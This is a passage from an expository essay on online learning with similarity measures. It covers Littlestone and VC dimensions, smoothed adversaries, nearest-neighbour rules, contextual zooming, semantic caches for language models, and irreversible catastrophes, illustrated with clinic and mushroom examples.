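Thresholds are much harder. With spot sizes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each policy recommends a biopsy for spots larger than some threshold a. The adversary first shows a spot of size 1/2. If the learner waits, the adversary declares that a biopsy was right, so a is below 1/2, and shows 1/4 next. If the learner chooses a biopsy, the adversary declares that waiting was right, so a is at least 1/2, and shows 3/4 next. The adversary can forever keep showing the midpoint of the interval where a might still lie and make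 the learner err every time, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

This is the cliff from the earlier X-ray example, and the clinic doesn't know the size at which it occurs. The adversary's power comes from its unlimited precision. If spots range up to 30 mm, then after 20 mistakes the adversary needs to set spot sizes to within about 30 millionths of a millimetre. A clinic that records sizes to the nearest tenth of a millimetre can distinguish only about 300 thresholds, so Halving would make at most 8 mistakes.

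A different measure, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), governs learning from random examples. It is the size of the largest set of contexts on which the policies in the class produce every possible pattern of actions. Thresholds can produce either action for a single spot, but no threshold recommends a biopsy for a 2 mm spot and waiting for a 4 mm spot. The same holds for any two different sizes, so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1.

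| Class of policies | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Any 16 candidates | at most 4 | at most 4 |
| Biopsy for one exact size only | 1 | 1 |
| Biopsy above a threshold | 1 | infinite |

VC dimension uses a set of contexts fixed in advance, while the adversary in Littlestone's game can choose each context in response to earlier answers. The VC dimension therefore never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, and a class can be easy to learn from random patients but impossible to learn when an adversary chooses the patients.

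### Smoothed contexts

Real contexts usually lie between random draws and an adversary's exact choices. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) studies an adversary who chooses only the probability distribution from which each context is drawn. The distribution is σ-smooth if no set of contexts is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. With σ = 1, the contexts are uniformly random. With σ = 0.01, the adversary has to spread each spot's size over at least 1% of the range, or 0.3 mm.

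That is enough to stop the adversary that keeps halving the interval where the threshold might lie. After seven mistakes, the interval is narrower than 1% of the range, so the adversary can no longer be sure of hitting it. After 20 mistakes, the chance of hitting it is below 1 in 10,000.

The learner can now replace the infinite class with a finite cover, a set of policies that includes a near match for every policy in the class, and run Hedge on that set. Suppose the clinic uses 100,000 evenly spaced thresholds. Any threshold fixed in advance differs from the nearest one in the cover on at most 0.000005 of the range. With σ = 0.01, a spot falls in that gap with probability at most 0.0005 in each round, or at most 5 times on average in 10,000 rounds. Hedge makes at most 240 more mistakes on average than the best threshold in the cover, so the expected regret is at most about 245.

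The proof is harder when the reference is the best threshold in hindsight, because an adversary that adapts to earlier rounds could try to steer contexts into one of the gaps. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine drawing many independent uniform contexts alongside each real one, and show how to link the two processes so that the real contexts are almost certainly all among the uniform draws. With σ = 0.01 and 2,000 uniform draws per round, the chance that any of 10,000 real contexts is missing is about 1 in 50,000. If the uniform draws rarely fall in any of the gaps, the real contexts cannot do so often either.

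For a class of VC dimension d, their regret bound is roughly √(T · d · ln(T/(dσ))), plus a smaller term, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better on some classes. This 2021 result requires only that the VC dimension be finite. The bound in an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020), also depended on the bracketing number, a measure of complexity that can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small.

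σ appears only inside a logarithm, so even quite concentrated contexts are manageable. If contexts have 100 features and each is confined to half its range, σ can be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but ln(1/σ) is only about 69. The smoothness assumption still rules out some realistic cases, such as a supplier who can choose the exact mushroom to send. The basic method also needs to know the base distribution, such as the uniform distribution, to build its cover. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) deals with learners that lack this knowledge.

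### When the nearest-neighbour rule recovers

Halving and Hedge compare candidate measures, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule keeps a single measure and corrects its errors by storing more cases.

In the worst case, the nearest neighbor rule never recovers, even when the right action depends only on whether a number is above or below zero. *Online Consistency of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* (Dasgupta and So, 2024) gives the sequence −1/3, 1/9, −1/27, 1/81 and so on. Each new number is closest to the one just before it, which is on the other side of zero, so the rule errs in every round. *Universal Online Learning with Bounded Loss* (2021) also contains a simple sequence of this kind. Dasgupta and So prove that, in a bounded space of the usual kind, a sequence that prevents recovery exists exactly when contexts with different right actions can be arbitrarily close together.

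Such sequences need the same unlimited precision that the adversary needs in Littlestone's game, and Dasgupta and So show that they are very rare under mild conditions. Their argument uses groups of contexts that share a right action and are closer to each other than to any context with a different right action. Once the learner has stored one member of a group, it handles every later member correctly, because the nearest stored case must have the same right action. It therefore makes at most one mistake per group, in whatever order the contexts arrive.

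For a threshold in the middle of the range from 0 to 1, the spots between 0.1 and 0.2 above the threshold form one group, those between 0.2 and 0.4 form another, and so on. Covering all spots more than a millionth away from the threshold takes 19 groups on each side, or 38 in all. If contexts are smooth with σ = 0.01, about 2 of 10,000 spots fall in the remaining strip. The nearest-neighbour rule then makes at most about 40 mistakes on average. This is a stronger guarantee than Hedge's 245, but it requires that some threshold is perfect, while Hedge's does not.

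With more features, the boundary between the two actions is larger and takes many more groups to cover. Dasgupta and So's bound on mistakes for smoothed contexts grows as the number of rounds raised to the power b/(b + 1), where b > 1 is the dimension of the boundary. With three features, b is typically 2, and the bound for a million rounds is about 10,000 mistakes, leaving out constants. With ten features, b is typically 9 and the bound is about 250,000. The error rate still goes to zero, but the improvement may be too slow for a clinic to ever notice.

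The rule's error rate can vanish under conditions weaker than smoothness. If the boundary between actions has zero volume, contexts need only fall rarely in very small regions in the long run. For more complicated boundaries, the chance of falling in such regions must be limited in every round. Otherwise, a few awkward stored cases can repeatedly be the nearest neighbours of later ones. *Universal Online Learning* (2022) constructs a process on the interval from 0 to 1 in which the nearest-neighbour rule's error rate tends to 100%, although another learning rule succeeds.

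### When every candidate merges the same contexts

Dasgupta and So assume that the right action depends only on the context as the learner measures it. If the clinic doesn't record texture, that assumption fails, and we can no longer expect any candidate to be perfect.

Suppose texture alone determines the right action, 30% of spots are irregular, and each spot's texture is independent of everything else the clinic knows. Without texture, the clinic has three features and 8 candidate measures. If a rule recommends a biopsy with probability q for some description, its error rate there is 0.3 × (1 − q) from waiting on irregular spots plus 0.7 × q from taking biopsies of smooth ones. The sum is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 0, so every rule errs at least 30% of the time on average. In general, if a description merges two kinds of context with shares p and 1 − p that need different actions,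 the lowest possible error rate is min(p, 1 − p). When the shares are equal, no rule does better than guessing, as Plaut and colleagues note of an adversary who sets the right action at random.

Hedge's regret bound still holds in this situation. If the best of the 8 candidates errs 3,000 times in 10,000 rounds, Hedge errs at most 3,102 times on average. Its regret per round is at most about 0.01 and shrinks with more rounds, but its error rate stays near 30%, because sublinear regret only means matching the best candidate, even when that candidate is flawed. The same was true of the mushroom trainee who couldn't tell the two places apart.

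The nearest-neighbour rule does worse. The stored case it copies is irregular 30% of the time, whatever the new spot is like, so the two textures differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. Storing more cases doesn't help, but a vote among many close neighbours would bring the error rate down to about 30%.

This result depends on the spots being independent of one another. If 95% of spots had the same texture as the previous one, perhaps because a specialist sends patients in batches, a learner could use the order of the patients as a substitute for texture. It could repeat the action that was right for the previous spot and be wrong only 5% of the time.

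The best rule also depends on the payoffs. In the clinic's original payoffs, waiting earns 0.9 on a smooth spot and 0.2 on an irregular one, and a biopsy always earns 0.7. Always waiting errs least often but averages 0.69, while always taking a biopsy averages 0.70. The second rule is wrong for 70% of patients, but each of its mistakes loses only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for each mistake from waiting. A policy that uses texture would average 0.84, so without that feature the clinic loses at least 0.14 per patient on average, however long it keeps learning.

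Similar losses arise in bandit problems, where the learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose. A model of the payoffs is misspecified if no setting of its parameters is exactly right. Suppose the best version of the model is off by at most ε for every context and action. A learner that has found this version and takes the action with the highest predicted payoff can still lose up to 2ε per round, because the model may overestimate that action's payoff by ε and underestimate the best action's by ε. Regret bounds for misspecified bandits therefore typically include a term for the regret incurred while learning, which grows more slowly than T, and a term proportional to ε·T that learning cannot remove.

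A simple case shows that some such term is unavoidable. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 + ε for smooth spots and 0.5 − ε for irregular ones, the other does the reverse, and the two textures are equally common. A learner that can't observe texture averages 0.5 whatever it does, while a policy that can observe it gets 0.5 + ε, so the gap after T rounds is εT. Hedge has the same shortfall, but its regret doesn't include it because its reference policy can't observe texture either.

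Recording texture would bring the number of candidates back to 16 and raise Hedge's limit from 102 to 118, so the clinic would risk 16 extra mistakes for a chance to avoid 3,000. Once somebody has thought of a candidate measure, adding it risks few extra mistakes. Finding or refining such a measure from the learner's own results is a separate problem.

### When contexts drift

The bounds for Halving and Hedge hold for any sequence of contexts, so drift does no harm if one candidate stays perfect throughout. If all the candidates are flawed, drift can change which one is best, even though the right action for each kind of spot stays the same.

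Suppose the clinic still can't see texture, and 10% of its first 5,000 spots are irregular but 90% of the next 5,000 are. One candidate always waits and another always takes a biopsy, and each errs about 5,000 times. Hedge quickly settles on waiting, which has made about 4,000 fewer mistakes than biopsy after the first 5,000 spots. That lead then shrinks by only 0.8 per round, so Hedge keeps waiting almost to the end and also errs about 5,000 times. Its regret against the best single candidate is close to zero, but a policy that switched from waiting to biopsy after the first 5,000 spots would have erred only 1,000 times.

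The remedy is to compare the learner with a reference policy that may change. In principle, the clinic can run Hedge over every possible switching policy. With 8 candidates and one switch, there are 8 × 8 × 9,999 of them, or about 640,000. Since Hedge's bound depends on the logarithm of that number, allowing for a few switches is affordable:

| Switches allowed in 10,000 rounds | Most that Hedge's expected mistakes can exceed the reference's | Per round |
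|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 259 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 413 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1,958 | 0.20 |

In the example, allowing one switch limits the clinic to about 1,259 mistakes on average, compared with about 5,000 for ordinary Hedge. Listing every switching policy soon becomes impractical, but the clinic can get nearly the same guarantee by redistributing a little of the total weight equally among the 8 candidates after each round. This keeps any candidate's weight from becoming so small that it takes thousands of rounds to recover. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* sets a stricter standard of low regret on every interval of rounds, not just over the whole run.

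If the best rule switches as often as once every 100 rounds, the bound stays near 0.20 per round however long the clinic continues, because the learner has too little time to learn each new rule before the next change. Even a reference that always switches at the right moment makes 1,000 mistakes in the example, since 10% of the spots in each half have the less common texture.

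## Learning a better similarity measure from one's own results

So far, the radiologist has told the clinic the right action for every spot. Suppose nobody does this any more, so the clinic has only bandit feedback. If a patient has a biopsy, the clinic never learns what waiting would have led to. Payoffs now also vary from patient to patient, so μ(x, a) is the average payoff of action a in context x. The clinic has to try an action on real patients to learn about its average payoff. A good similarity measure reduces the number of trials needed, because each result is also evidence about similar cases.

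### Contextual zooming

*Contextual Bandits with Similarity Information* (Slivkins, 2009) gives an algorithm called contextual zooming, which groups cases coarsely at first and more finely as results come in. It needs a distance between any two context-action pairs and assumes that their average payoffs never differ by more than that distance. This is Lipschitz continuity with L = 1. If L is another known number, the clinic can multiply every distance by it.

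Suppose the clinic records only size, rescaled so that 30 mm counts as 1, and puts waiting and biopsy at distance 1 from each other. Results for one action are then no evidence about the other. The algorithm keeps a list of active balls, each containing every pair within some radius of its centre. The first ball has radius 1 and contains everything. Each later ball contains a range of sizes for a single action. Every ball has a score:

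score = average payoff so far + radius + confidence term, where the confidence term is 4 · √(ln T / (1 + n)) and n is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the ball.

The confidence term allows for luck, and it shrinks as results accumulate. The radius term allows for the fact that the results came from other sizes within the ball, whose payoffs may differ from the payoff at the centre. The algorithm lowers the score if results from a nearby ball imply a tighter limit. It then adds the radius once more, so that the final score is an optimistic estimate for every pair in the ball. Each round goes like this:

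1. A spot arrives, and the algorithm finds the active balls that cover its size. Where a small ball overlaps a larger one, the small ball takes over.
2. It chooses the ball with the highest score and takes that ball's action.
3. It records the payoff. If the ball's confidence term is now no larger than its radius, the algorithm creates a new ball with half the radius, centred on the present context and action.

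Once a ball meets the condition in step 3, more results in it add little, because they reduce only the uncertainty from luck. With a horizon of a million rounds, a ball of radius 1 reaches this point after about 220 choices, one of radius 1/2 after about 880, and one of radius 1/8 after about 14,000. Since the algorithm favours balls with high scores, it makes fine distinctions mainly among common contexts and promising actions.

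The regret bound can be derived as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms. A choice from a ball of radius r loses at most about r. The algorithm uses each such ball about 1/r² times before relying on smaller ones, so each ball adds about 1/r to the regret. If covering the relevant pairs takes about r^(−d) balls, where d is the effective dimension, all the balls of radius r together add about r^(−(d+1)). The rounds that use smaller balls lose at most about r each, or rT in total. These two amounts are equal when r = T^(−1/(d+2)), which gives regret of order T^((1+d)/(2+d)).

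| Effective dimension d | Radius at which the costs balance | Balls of that radius | Regret at T = 1,000,000 | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

These figures show how regret grows, but the constants are too large to give a clinic a useful guarantee. Slivkins proves that a choice from a ball of radius r almost certainly loses at most 14r. When r is 1/8, this bound is 1.75, which is uninformative because no choice can lose more than 1.

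The effective dimension can be much lower than the number of features, because it excludes clearly bad actions and counts only pairs whose payoff is within about 12r of the best for that context. *Bandits and experts in metric spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2013) studies the version without contexts and gives an extreme example. If payoff falls in proportion to distance from the best action, the effective dimension is 0, however many dimensions the space of actions has. In the worst case, zooming does no better than a fixed grid of equal cells, and no algorithm can improve on the exponent.

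### The same algorithm with a flawed measure

The radius term is correct only if the distance is correct. In the earlier cliff example, the payoff of waiting is 0.9 for spots up to 3.00 mm and 0.2 from 3.01 mm upwards, while the payoff of a biopsy is always 0.7. A waiting ball of radius 1/16 centred at 3 mm covers sizes from 1.1 to 4.9 mm. The distance implies that payoffs in this ball are within 1/16 of the payoff at the centre, but they differ by 0.7 across the cliff. If half of the spots fall on each side, the average payoff of waiting in this ball is 0.55, although the true payoff for each spot is either 0.9 or 0.2.

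Splitting can fix this. A ball of half the radius centred at 2 mm covers only safe sizes, and its average rises to 0.9. A smaller ball around 3 mm still mixes safe and dangerous spots, but across a range half as wide. Each halving narrows the range of sizes where the clinic can go wrong.

However, a ball produces smaller ones only if the algorithm keeps choosing it. Just before a ball splits, its score is at most about its average plus three times its radius. The score for a biopsy will almost certainly stay at or above 0.7. The mixed ball of radius 1/16 can still exceed that, since its limit is about 0.55 + 0.19 = 0.74. For a mixed ball of radius 1/32, the limit is about 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64, so the algorithm stops choosing it before it splits. Safe spots that no other waiting ball covers then get a biopsy for the rest of the horizon, at a loss of 0.2 each.

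The clinic can prevent this by assuming a large enough L. The payoff of waiting falls by 0.7 over 0.01 mm, which is 1/3,000 of the range, so L has to be at least 2,100. With d = 1, the worst-case regret calculated above grows with the cube root of L, so it would be about 13 times as large, rising from 10,000 to about 130,000 in a million rounds.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the zooming algorithm without contexts needs its similarity assumption only for pairs of actions that include the best one. A sudden difference in outcome between two similar but poor treatments therefore does not affect the guarantee.

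Now suppose there is no cliff, but the clinic doesn't record texture and 30% of spots are irregular at every size. As in the last section, waiting averages 0.69 and a biopsy 0.70. Every ball, however small, contains the same mixture of textures, so splitting doesn't help. It also wastes trials, because each new ball starts without results.

The algorithm's assumptions all hold in this case. Average payoffs are the same at every size, so Slivkins's condition holds exactly, and the effect of texture looks like random variation between patients. The regret guarantee also holds, but only against policies based on size, so the error floor described in the last section remains.

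A person looking at the records could partly distinguish the two problems. In both, waiting turns out well for some patients in a large ball and badly for others. If the problem is a cliff, the good and bad results separate as the balls get smaller, but if a feature is missing, even the smallest balls contain both. Bad luck also leaves both in the smallest balls, so the person can't tell from the payoffs alone whether there is a feature worth looking for.

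### Learning the distance between actions

Zooming adjusts how finely it applies a distance without changing the distance itself. Wanigasekara and Yu (2019), in *Nonparametric Contextual Bandits in an Unknown Metric Space*, start without any measure of similarity between actions and estimate one from payoffs. They target problems with very many actions, such as choosing which of an online shop's thousands of products to recommend.

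Their algorithm groups contexts and actions into balls as zooming does. When a ball has enough results for its average to be reliable, the algorithm sets it aside for more sampling and then does the following:

1. It divides the ball's range of contexts into 64 equal intervals and tries every action in the ball a set number of times in each.
2. It estimates a payoff curve for each action by averaging the results from the nearest contexts.
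3. For each half of the range, it measures how far apart every two curves are, using the root of their average squared difference at 200 points and correcting for noise.
4. It puts actions with similar curves into the same group, and each group becomes a new ball.

Two actions are therefore close if they give about the same reward in the same contexts, regardless of their descriptions. In Wanigasekara and Yu's simulation, each action had a label between 0 and 1, and rewards followed a zigzag as the label increased. The actions labelled 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 had identical rewards in every context, while the rewards for those labelled 0.1 and 0.2 could differ by 0.4.

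With 200 actions and 100,000 rounds, a version that was given the true payoff distances did best throughout. A version that used the difference between labels did worse, because that difference doesn't capture the repeating pattern. A version that learned about each action separately took longest to reach the best policy. The algorithm that learned its distances did poorly at first, since it had to sample every action, and then improved as the groups became accurate.

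The main weakness is the number of trials needed before the first grouping. With this simulation's settings, the theory's formula requires about 10 trials for each of 200 actions in each of 64 intervals, or about 128,000 trials. That is more than the whole simulation contained, so the simulation apparently used less data for the first grouping than the guarantee requires. Wanigasekara and Yu do say that the number of trials needs careful tuning.

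The method also doesn't solve the clinic's problem. It learns which actions are alike, but for contexts it relies on an ordinary distance and a known L. If the clinic had 200 treatments and no record of texture, the algorithm would group the treatments by their average results across both textures.

### Learning which features matter

*Nonparametric Online Regression while Learning the Metric* (Kuzborskij and Cesa-Bianchi, 2017) presents an algorithm that learns a distance between contexts. In each round, the learner predicts a number, such as the payoff of waiting, and then sees the true value, perhaps with noise. This is easier than learning from bandit feedback, because the learner sees the value whatever it predicts.

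In the simplest case, the distance they learn has one weight per feature:

distance(x, z) = √(w₁(x₁ − z₁)² + w₂(x₂ − z₂)² + …).

The general version, called a Mahalanobis distance, can also weight combinations of features, such as size plus density. To choose the weights, the learner estimates how steeply the value changes along each feature, squares the slopes and averages them over past contexts. Features with a large effect on the value therefore get large weights, while the weight of a feature with no effect shrinks towards zero because its slope is zero everywhere.

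The learner works in phases of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on. During each phase, it predicts the value of a new case by averaging the values of nearby past cases, using the distance from the previous phase. It also updates its estimates of the slopes, which it uses to set a new distance for the next phase. Because each phase is twice as long as the one before, the poor early distances affect only a small share of all rounds.

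Learning the similarity measure can greatly lower the regret bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound over T rounds is T^(ρ/(1+ρ)), where ρ is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions whose weight is too large to ignore. If the clinic records ten features and all matter equally, the bound for a million rounds is about 280,000. If two have a weight of 1 and the others are below 0.0001, ρ is 2 and the bound falls to 10,000. The cutoff for ignoring a weight shrinks as T grows, so a feature with a small effect can be negligible over a thousand rounds but not over a million.

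This method addresses the problem of wrong weights. However, its guarantee requires three things that the clinic may not have:

- The value must change smoothly with the features, which rules out a true cliff.
- The contexts must be random draws that can fall anywhere in the space of features. At a clinic where every small spot is smooth and every large one irregular, the learner never sees what happens when texture changes and size doesn't.
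- The features must be in the record. A weight for texture is no use to a clinic that doesn't write texture down.

As future work, Kuzborskij and Cesa-Bianchi suggest a further improvement for classification, in which groups would shrink based on how many mistakes they have produced rather than on time. Groups without mistakes could then stay large, which would suit payoffs that are flat in most places and steep in a few.

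### The price of not knowing the smoothness

Slivkins's algorithm, like most others of this kind, must be given a limit, L, on how fast payoffs can change. *Lipschitz Bandits* (Magureanu, Combes and Proutiere, 2014) proves a lower bound on the long-run regret of any reasonable algorithm. The bound is lower when the algorithm is given L than when it treats the actions as unrelated, because L can rule out actions with few trials or none.

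Suppose the actions are doses of a drug from 0 to 1. After many trials, the best dose so far gives a reward of 0.8, and a dose of 0.5 gives 0.3. If the learner assumes L = 2, it calculates that a dose of 0.6 can give at most 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it has no reason to try it. But if the true L is 10, that dose might be the best. The learner will not find out, because it never tries the dose that would show its assumption is wrong.

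The obvious remedy is to estimate smoothness from the results. Researchers often describe smoothness by an exponent β, where contexts at distance s can differ in payoff by at most about s^β. This is Lipschitz continuity when β = 1, while β = 0.5 allows contexts 0.01 apart to differ in payoff by about 0.1.

A learner with one feature can divide the feature's range into equal intervals and find the best action separately in each. Wide intervals combine contexts that differ, and narrow ones contain too few results. Over a million rounds, the best width is 0.01 if β = 1 and 0.001 if β = 0.5. The table gives the approximate regret for each width, again leaving out constants.

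| True smoothness | Learner assumes β = 1 | Learner assumes β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| β = 0.5 | 100,000 | 32,000 |

An ideal learner would get the lower figure in each row without knowing which row it was in. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) calls a learner "adaptive" if it does almost as well as it would if it knew the smoothness beforehand. According to *Active Bipartite Ranking with Smooth Posterior Distributions* (2026), Locatelli and Carpentier showed in 2018 that a learner minimising total regret over a continuous range of actions cannot adapt optimally. In *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019), Gur, Momeni and Wager prove a similar result for problems with contexts. It rules out adaptation between some pairs of smoothness levels but leaves open whether other pairs allow it.

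*Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) attributes the impossibility partly to incomplete feedback. To do well when payoffs are smooth, a learner has to stop trying actions that look bad after a few results. But if payoffs are rough, one of those actions may be excellent in a narrow range of contexts, and the learner can only find out by trying them again. A learner that saw the payoff of every action, including the ones it didn't choose, could find out without trying them.

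Gur, Momeni and Wager make adaptation possible again by adding a condition called self-similarity. Loosely, payoffs must be about as rough at coarse scales as at fine ones, so that a learner can estimate β from coarse comparisons early on. The condition excludes payoffs that look flat until the learner examines a very small range. For example, suppose waiting is safe at every size except between 3.00 and 3.01 mm. Averages over whole millimetres would hardly show the exception, and a learner that relied on them would treat the payoffs as smooth.

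Whether real payoffs are self-similar is an empirical question, but a learner can't answer it from the coarse results that self-similarity is supposed to let it rely on. If a hidden exception would do serious harm, it seems safer to assume rough payoffs and accept the higher regret. In the table, assuming β = 0.5 when payoffs are smooth leads to a regret of 22,000, while the opposite mistake leads to 68,000.

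### Declining and never finding out

With some actions, the learner gets no information. Suppose the restaurant's expert now checks only the mushrooms that the trainee keeps. Discarding a mushroom still earns a reward of 0.6, but nobody finds out whether it was edible. This is one-sided feedback, which researchers also call "apple tasting" because a taster has to bite into an apple to learn whether it is good.

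If 80% of a new kind of mushroom are edible, keeping them has an average payoff of 0.8. The trainee starts by keeping them and continues as long as the average payoff so far is at least 0.6. The trainee discards that kind from then on if the first mushroom is poisonous (an average of 0), or if the first is edible and the second poisonous (an average of 0.5). The chance of one or the other is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. The trainee then loses 0.2 per mushroom on average, or about 2,000 over 10,000 mushrooms, and gets no further evidence to correct the mistake.

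The opposite mistake corrects itself. If only 20% of a kind are edible but the first one happens to be good, the trainee keeps the next few. Most of them turn out to be poisonous, and the average soon falls below 0.6.

It is also hard for a supervisor to spot when a trainee wrongly declines good mushrooms. An expert who checks the basket finds few errors, because the declined mushrooms aren't in it. A trainee who declines too many can therefore look more accurate than one who declines the right number. Judging by similarity makes the problem worse, since one bad mushroom can lead the trainee to decline everything that looks like it.

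The trainee can fix this by keeping some mushrooms they would rather discard. If they keep the first 100 of every new kind, the average has a standard error of at most 0.05, which is small enough to tell 0.8 from 0.6. For a kind that is only 20% edible, each test loses 0.4 on average, so the tests lose about 40 in total, much less than the loss of 2,000 they avoid. In contextual zooming, the confidence term has the same effect, because it keeps the score of an action with few results high until the algorithm has tried it more often.

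A finer measure of similarity increases the loss from exploration because the trainee has more kinds to test. Testing 50 mostly poisonous kinds separately loses 2,000 in total. A single round of tests also can't detect later changes in the mushrooms. Continuing to keep one in every hundred would eventually reveal a change, with a loss of about 0.004 per mushroom for a kind that stays bad.

All this assumes that a poisonous mushroom gives the restaurant a payoff no worse than 0. If someone might eat it, asking an expert is a better way to get the information.

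### Caches that reuse answers to similar prompts

One-sided feedback also occurs in semantic caches, a common type of software. A company that runs a chatbot can save time and money by storing the language model's answers and reusing them. For each new prompt, a semantic cache finds the stored prompt with the most similar vector, as the hospital agent did with past questions. If the similarity is above a threshold, the cache returns the stored answer without running the model. For example, a user who asks "What is the capital of Canada?" can get the answer stored for "Which city is Canada's capital?"

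Existing caches mostly use one threshold for every prompt, such as 0.8. Suppose a rewording of the question about Canada has a similarity of 0.85 to the stored version, while "Who won the 2022 World Cup?" has a similarity of 0.95 to the same question about 2018. A threshold of 0.8 reuses both answers, and the second is wrong. A threshold of 0.96 avoids the error but also rejects the rewording. No threshold can accept the rewording and reject the World Cup match, because the wrong match has the higher similarity.

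Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) found in *vCache* that, across 45,000 samples from a classification benchmark, correct and incorrect matches had heavily overlapping similarities, and the best threshold varied widely from one stored prompt to another. According to *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), a single cutoff either exceeds the error limit or accepts little more than exact repeats.

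The vCache system learns a separate threshold for each stored prompt while it is running. When a new prompt arrives, the system works like this:

1. It finds the most similar stored prompt and estimates the probability p that the stored answer is right for the new prompt.
2. It runs the model with a probability that depends on p, and otherwise returns the stored answer.
3. If it runs the model, it compares the new answer with the stored one and records whether they match, together with the similarity. If they don't match, it also stores the new prompt and its answer.

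The estimate in step 1 comes from an S-shaped curve that the system fits to the records for that stored prompt:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t))),

where s is the similarity, t is the similarity at which p reaches one half, and γ sets how steep the curve is. For the World Cup question, the system would learn a high t after a few mismatches. For the question about Canada, t could stay low.

The probability of running the model follows from the error limit δ that the user chooses. Schroeder and colleagues count a new answer from the model as correct by definition. If the system runs the model with probability τ, its answer is therefore correct with probability τ + (1 − τ)p. Setting this to at least 1 − δ gives

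τ ≥ (1 − δ − p) / (1 − p).

For δ = 1%, the formula has these consequences:

| Chance p that the stored answer is right | Model runs | Stored answer returned | Errors among returned stored answers | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 98% | 50% | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The guarantee covers all answers together, so a user who gets a stored answer can face a much higher risk than δ, as the first two rows show. The exact value of p is unknown, so the system uses a cautious estimate that allows for the small number of records.

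The feedback here is one-sided in the opposite direction from the trainee's. The cache learns whether a stored answer was right only when it runs the model, not when it returns the stored answer. A cache that reuses too much therefore collects less of the evidence that would correct it than one that reuses too little and keeps running the model. Random checks are again the remedy, though they require extra model runs. In the last row of the table, however, the checks stop, so if the right answer later changes, say because a country elects a new president, the cache can keep returning the old one.

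The method also handles a missing feature better than the clinic did. If the vectors barely reflect the year in a question, the system will record both matches and mismatches at a similarity of 0.95. It can't separate the two, but p stays low, so it runs the model more often, which keeps errors within the limit but reduces the savings. The error limit depends on the S-shaped curve fitting reasonably well. *MVR-cache* (2026), which builds on the same model, describes the guarantee as holding "under mild assumptions", one of which is that a higher similarity never makes a stored answer less likely to be right. But an exact rewording of the World Cup question could score lower than the same question about another year, and then no curve of this shape would fit well.

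Schroeder and colleagues tested the system with three ways of turning prompts into vectors, two language models and five datasets. They report that it consistently stayed within the error limit. Compared with fixed thresholds and with vectors specially trained for caching, it reused answers up to 12.5 times as often and had error rates up to 26 times lower, though typical gains would be smaller.

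A more direct approach is to have a language model judge every match before the cache returns an answer. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching* points out that this adds a model call to many requests, and the delay cancels much of the cache's benefit.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the model's answers were right. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache built on the vCache design but with a different method for producing the vectors. The model itself was right only 8% to 38% of the time on the test tasks, and between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were wrong. The cache was repeating the model's mistakes, much like the agents that Xiong and colleagues studied when they stored everything. *Many Steps into One* also tried a cache that stored only verified answers and returned them only for exact repeats of a question. It gave almost no outdated answers, but it could answer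 just 13% of queries in one step.

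## When a mistake cannot be undone

The learners in the last section found out about actions by trying them. The restaurant's trainee could keep a hundred mushrooms of every new kind because an expert removed the poisonous ones before anyone ate them. If the trainee had to test each kind by eating it, one death cap could kill them, and they could not learn from the mistake.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two actions. One leads to Heaven, where every later round earns a reward of 1, and the other to Hell, where every later round earns 0. The learner cannot leave either place and has no information about which action leads where.

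The first action determines every later reward, so the learner cannot correct a mistake by trial and error. Suppose it takes the left-hand action with probability p. Over T rounds, it loses p(T − 1) on average if that action leads to Hell, and (1 − p)(T − 1) if it leads to Heaven. At least one of these amounts is (T − 1)/2 or more, so no learner can have sublinear regret in both cases.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a similar trap. She adds that algorithms with general regret guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore partly at random. Their guarantees hold only under assumptions that rule out permanent traps. Some papers assume that the learner can always get back to where it was, and others assume that it is reset to its starting point at regular intervals. Assuming regular resets is reasonable for a video game but not for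 surgery.

A less obvious way to assume the problem away is to measure regret on the learner's own path. The usual definition does this by comparing what the learner earned with what the reference policy would have earned in the contexts the learner met. This works for the mushroom trainee, because keeping one mushroom doesn't change which one comes next. But a learner that enters Hell in the first of 1,000 rounds meets only Hell from then on, and the reference policy would earn nothing there either, so the learner's measured regret is zero.

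Plaut and colleagues instead let the mentor start from the same context and follow its own path. The mentor goes to Heaven and earns 1 in each of the remaining 999 rounds, so the learner's regret is 999.

### Payoffs as chances of survival

To study such mistakes, Plaut, Zhu and Russell change the online learning problem in several ways:

- The payoff μ(x, a) is the chance of getting through the present round without a catastrophe, given that there has been none so far. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, so a car crash or a serious medical error counts.
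- The payoffs of all the rounds multiply instead of adding up. Their product is the chance of getting through the whole run.
- The learner never sees a payoff. A driver who gets home safely knows that there was no crash, but not whether the chance of one was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.
- The learner can ask a mentor, who then chooses the action for that round. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one.

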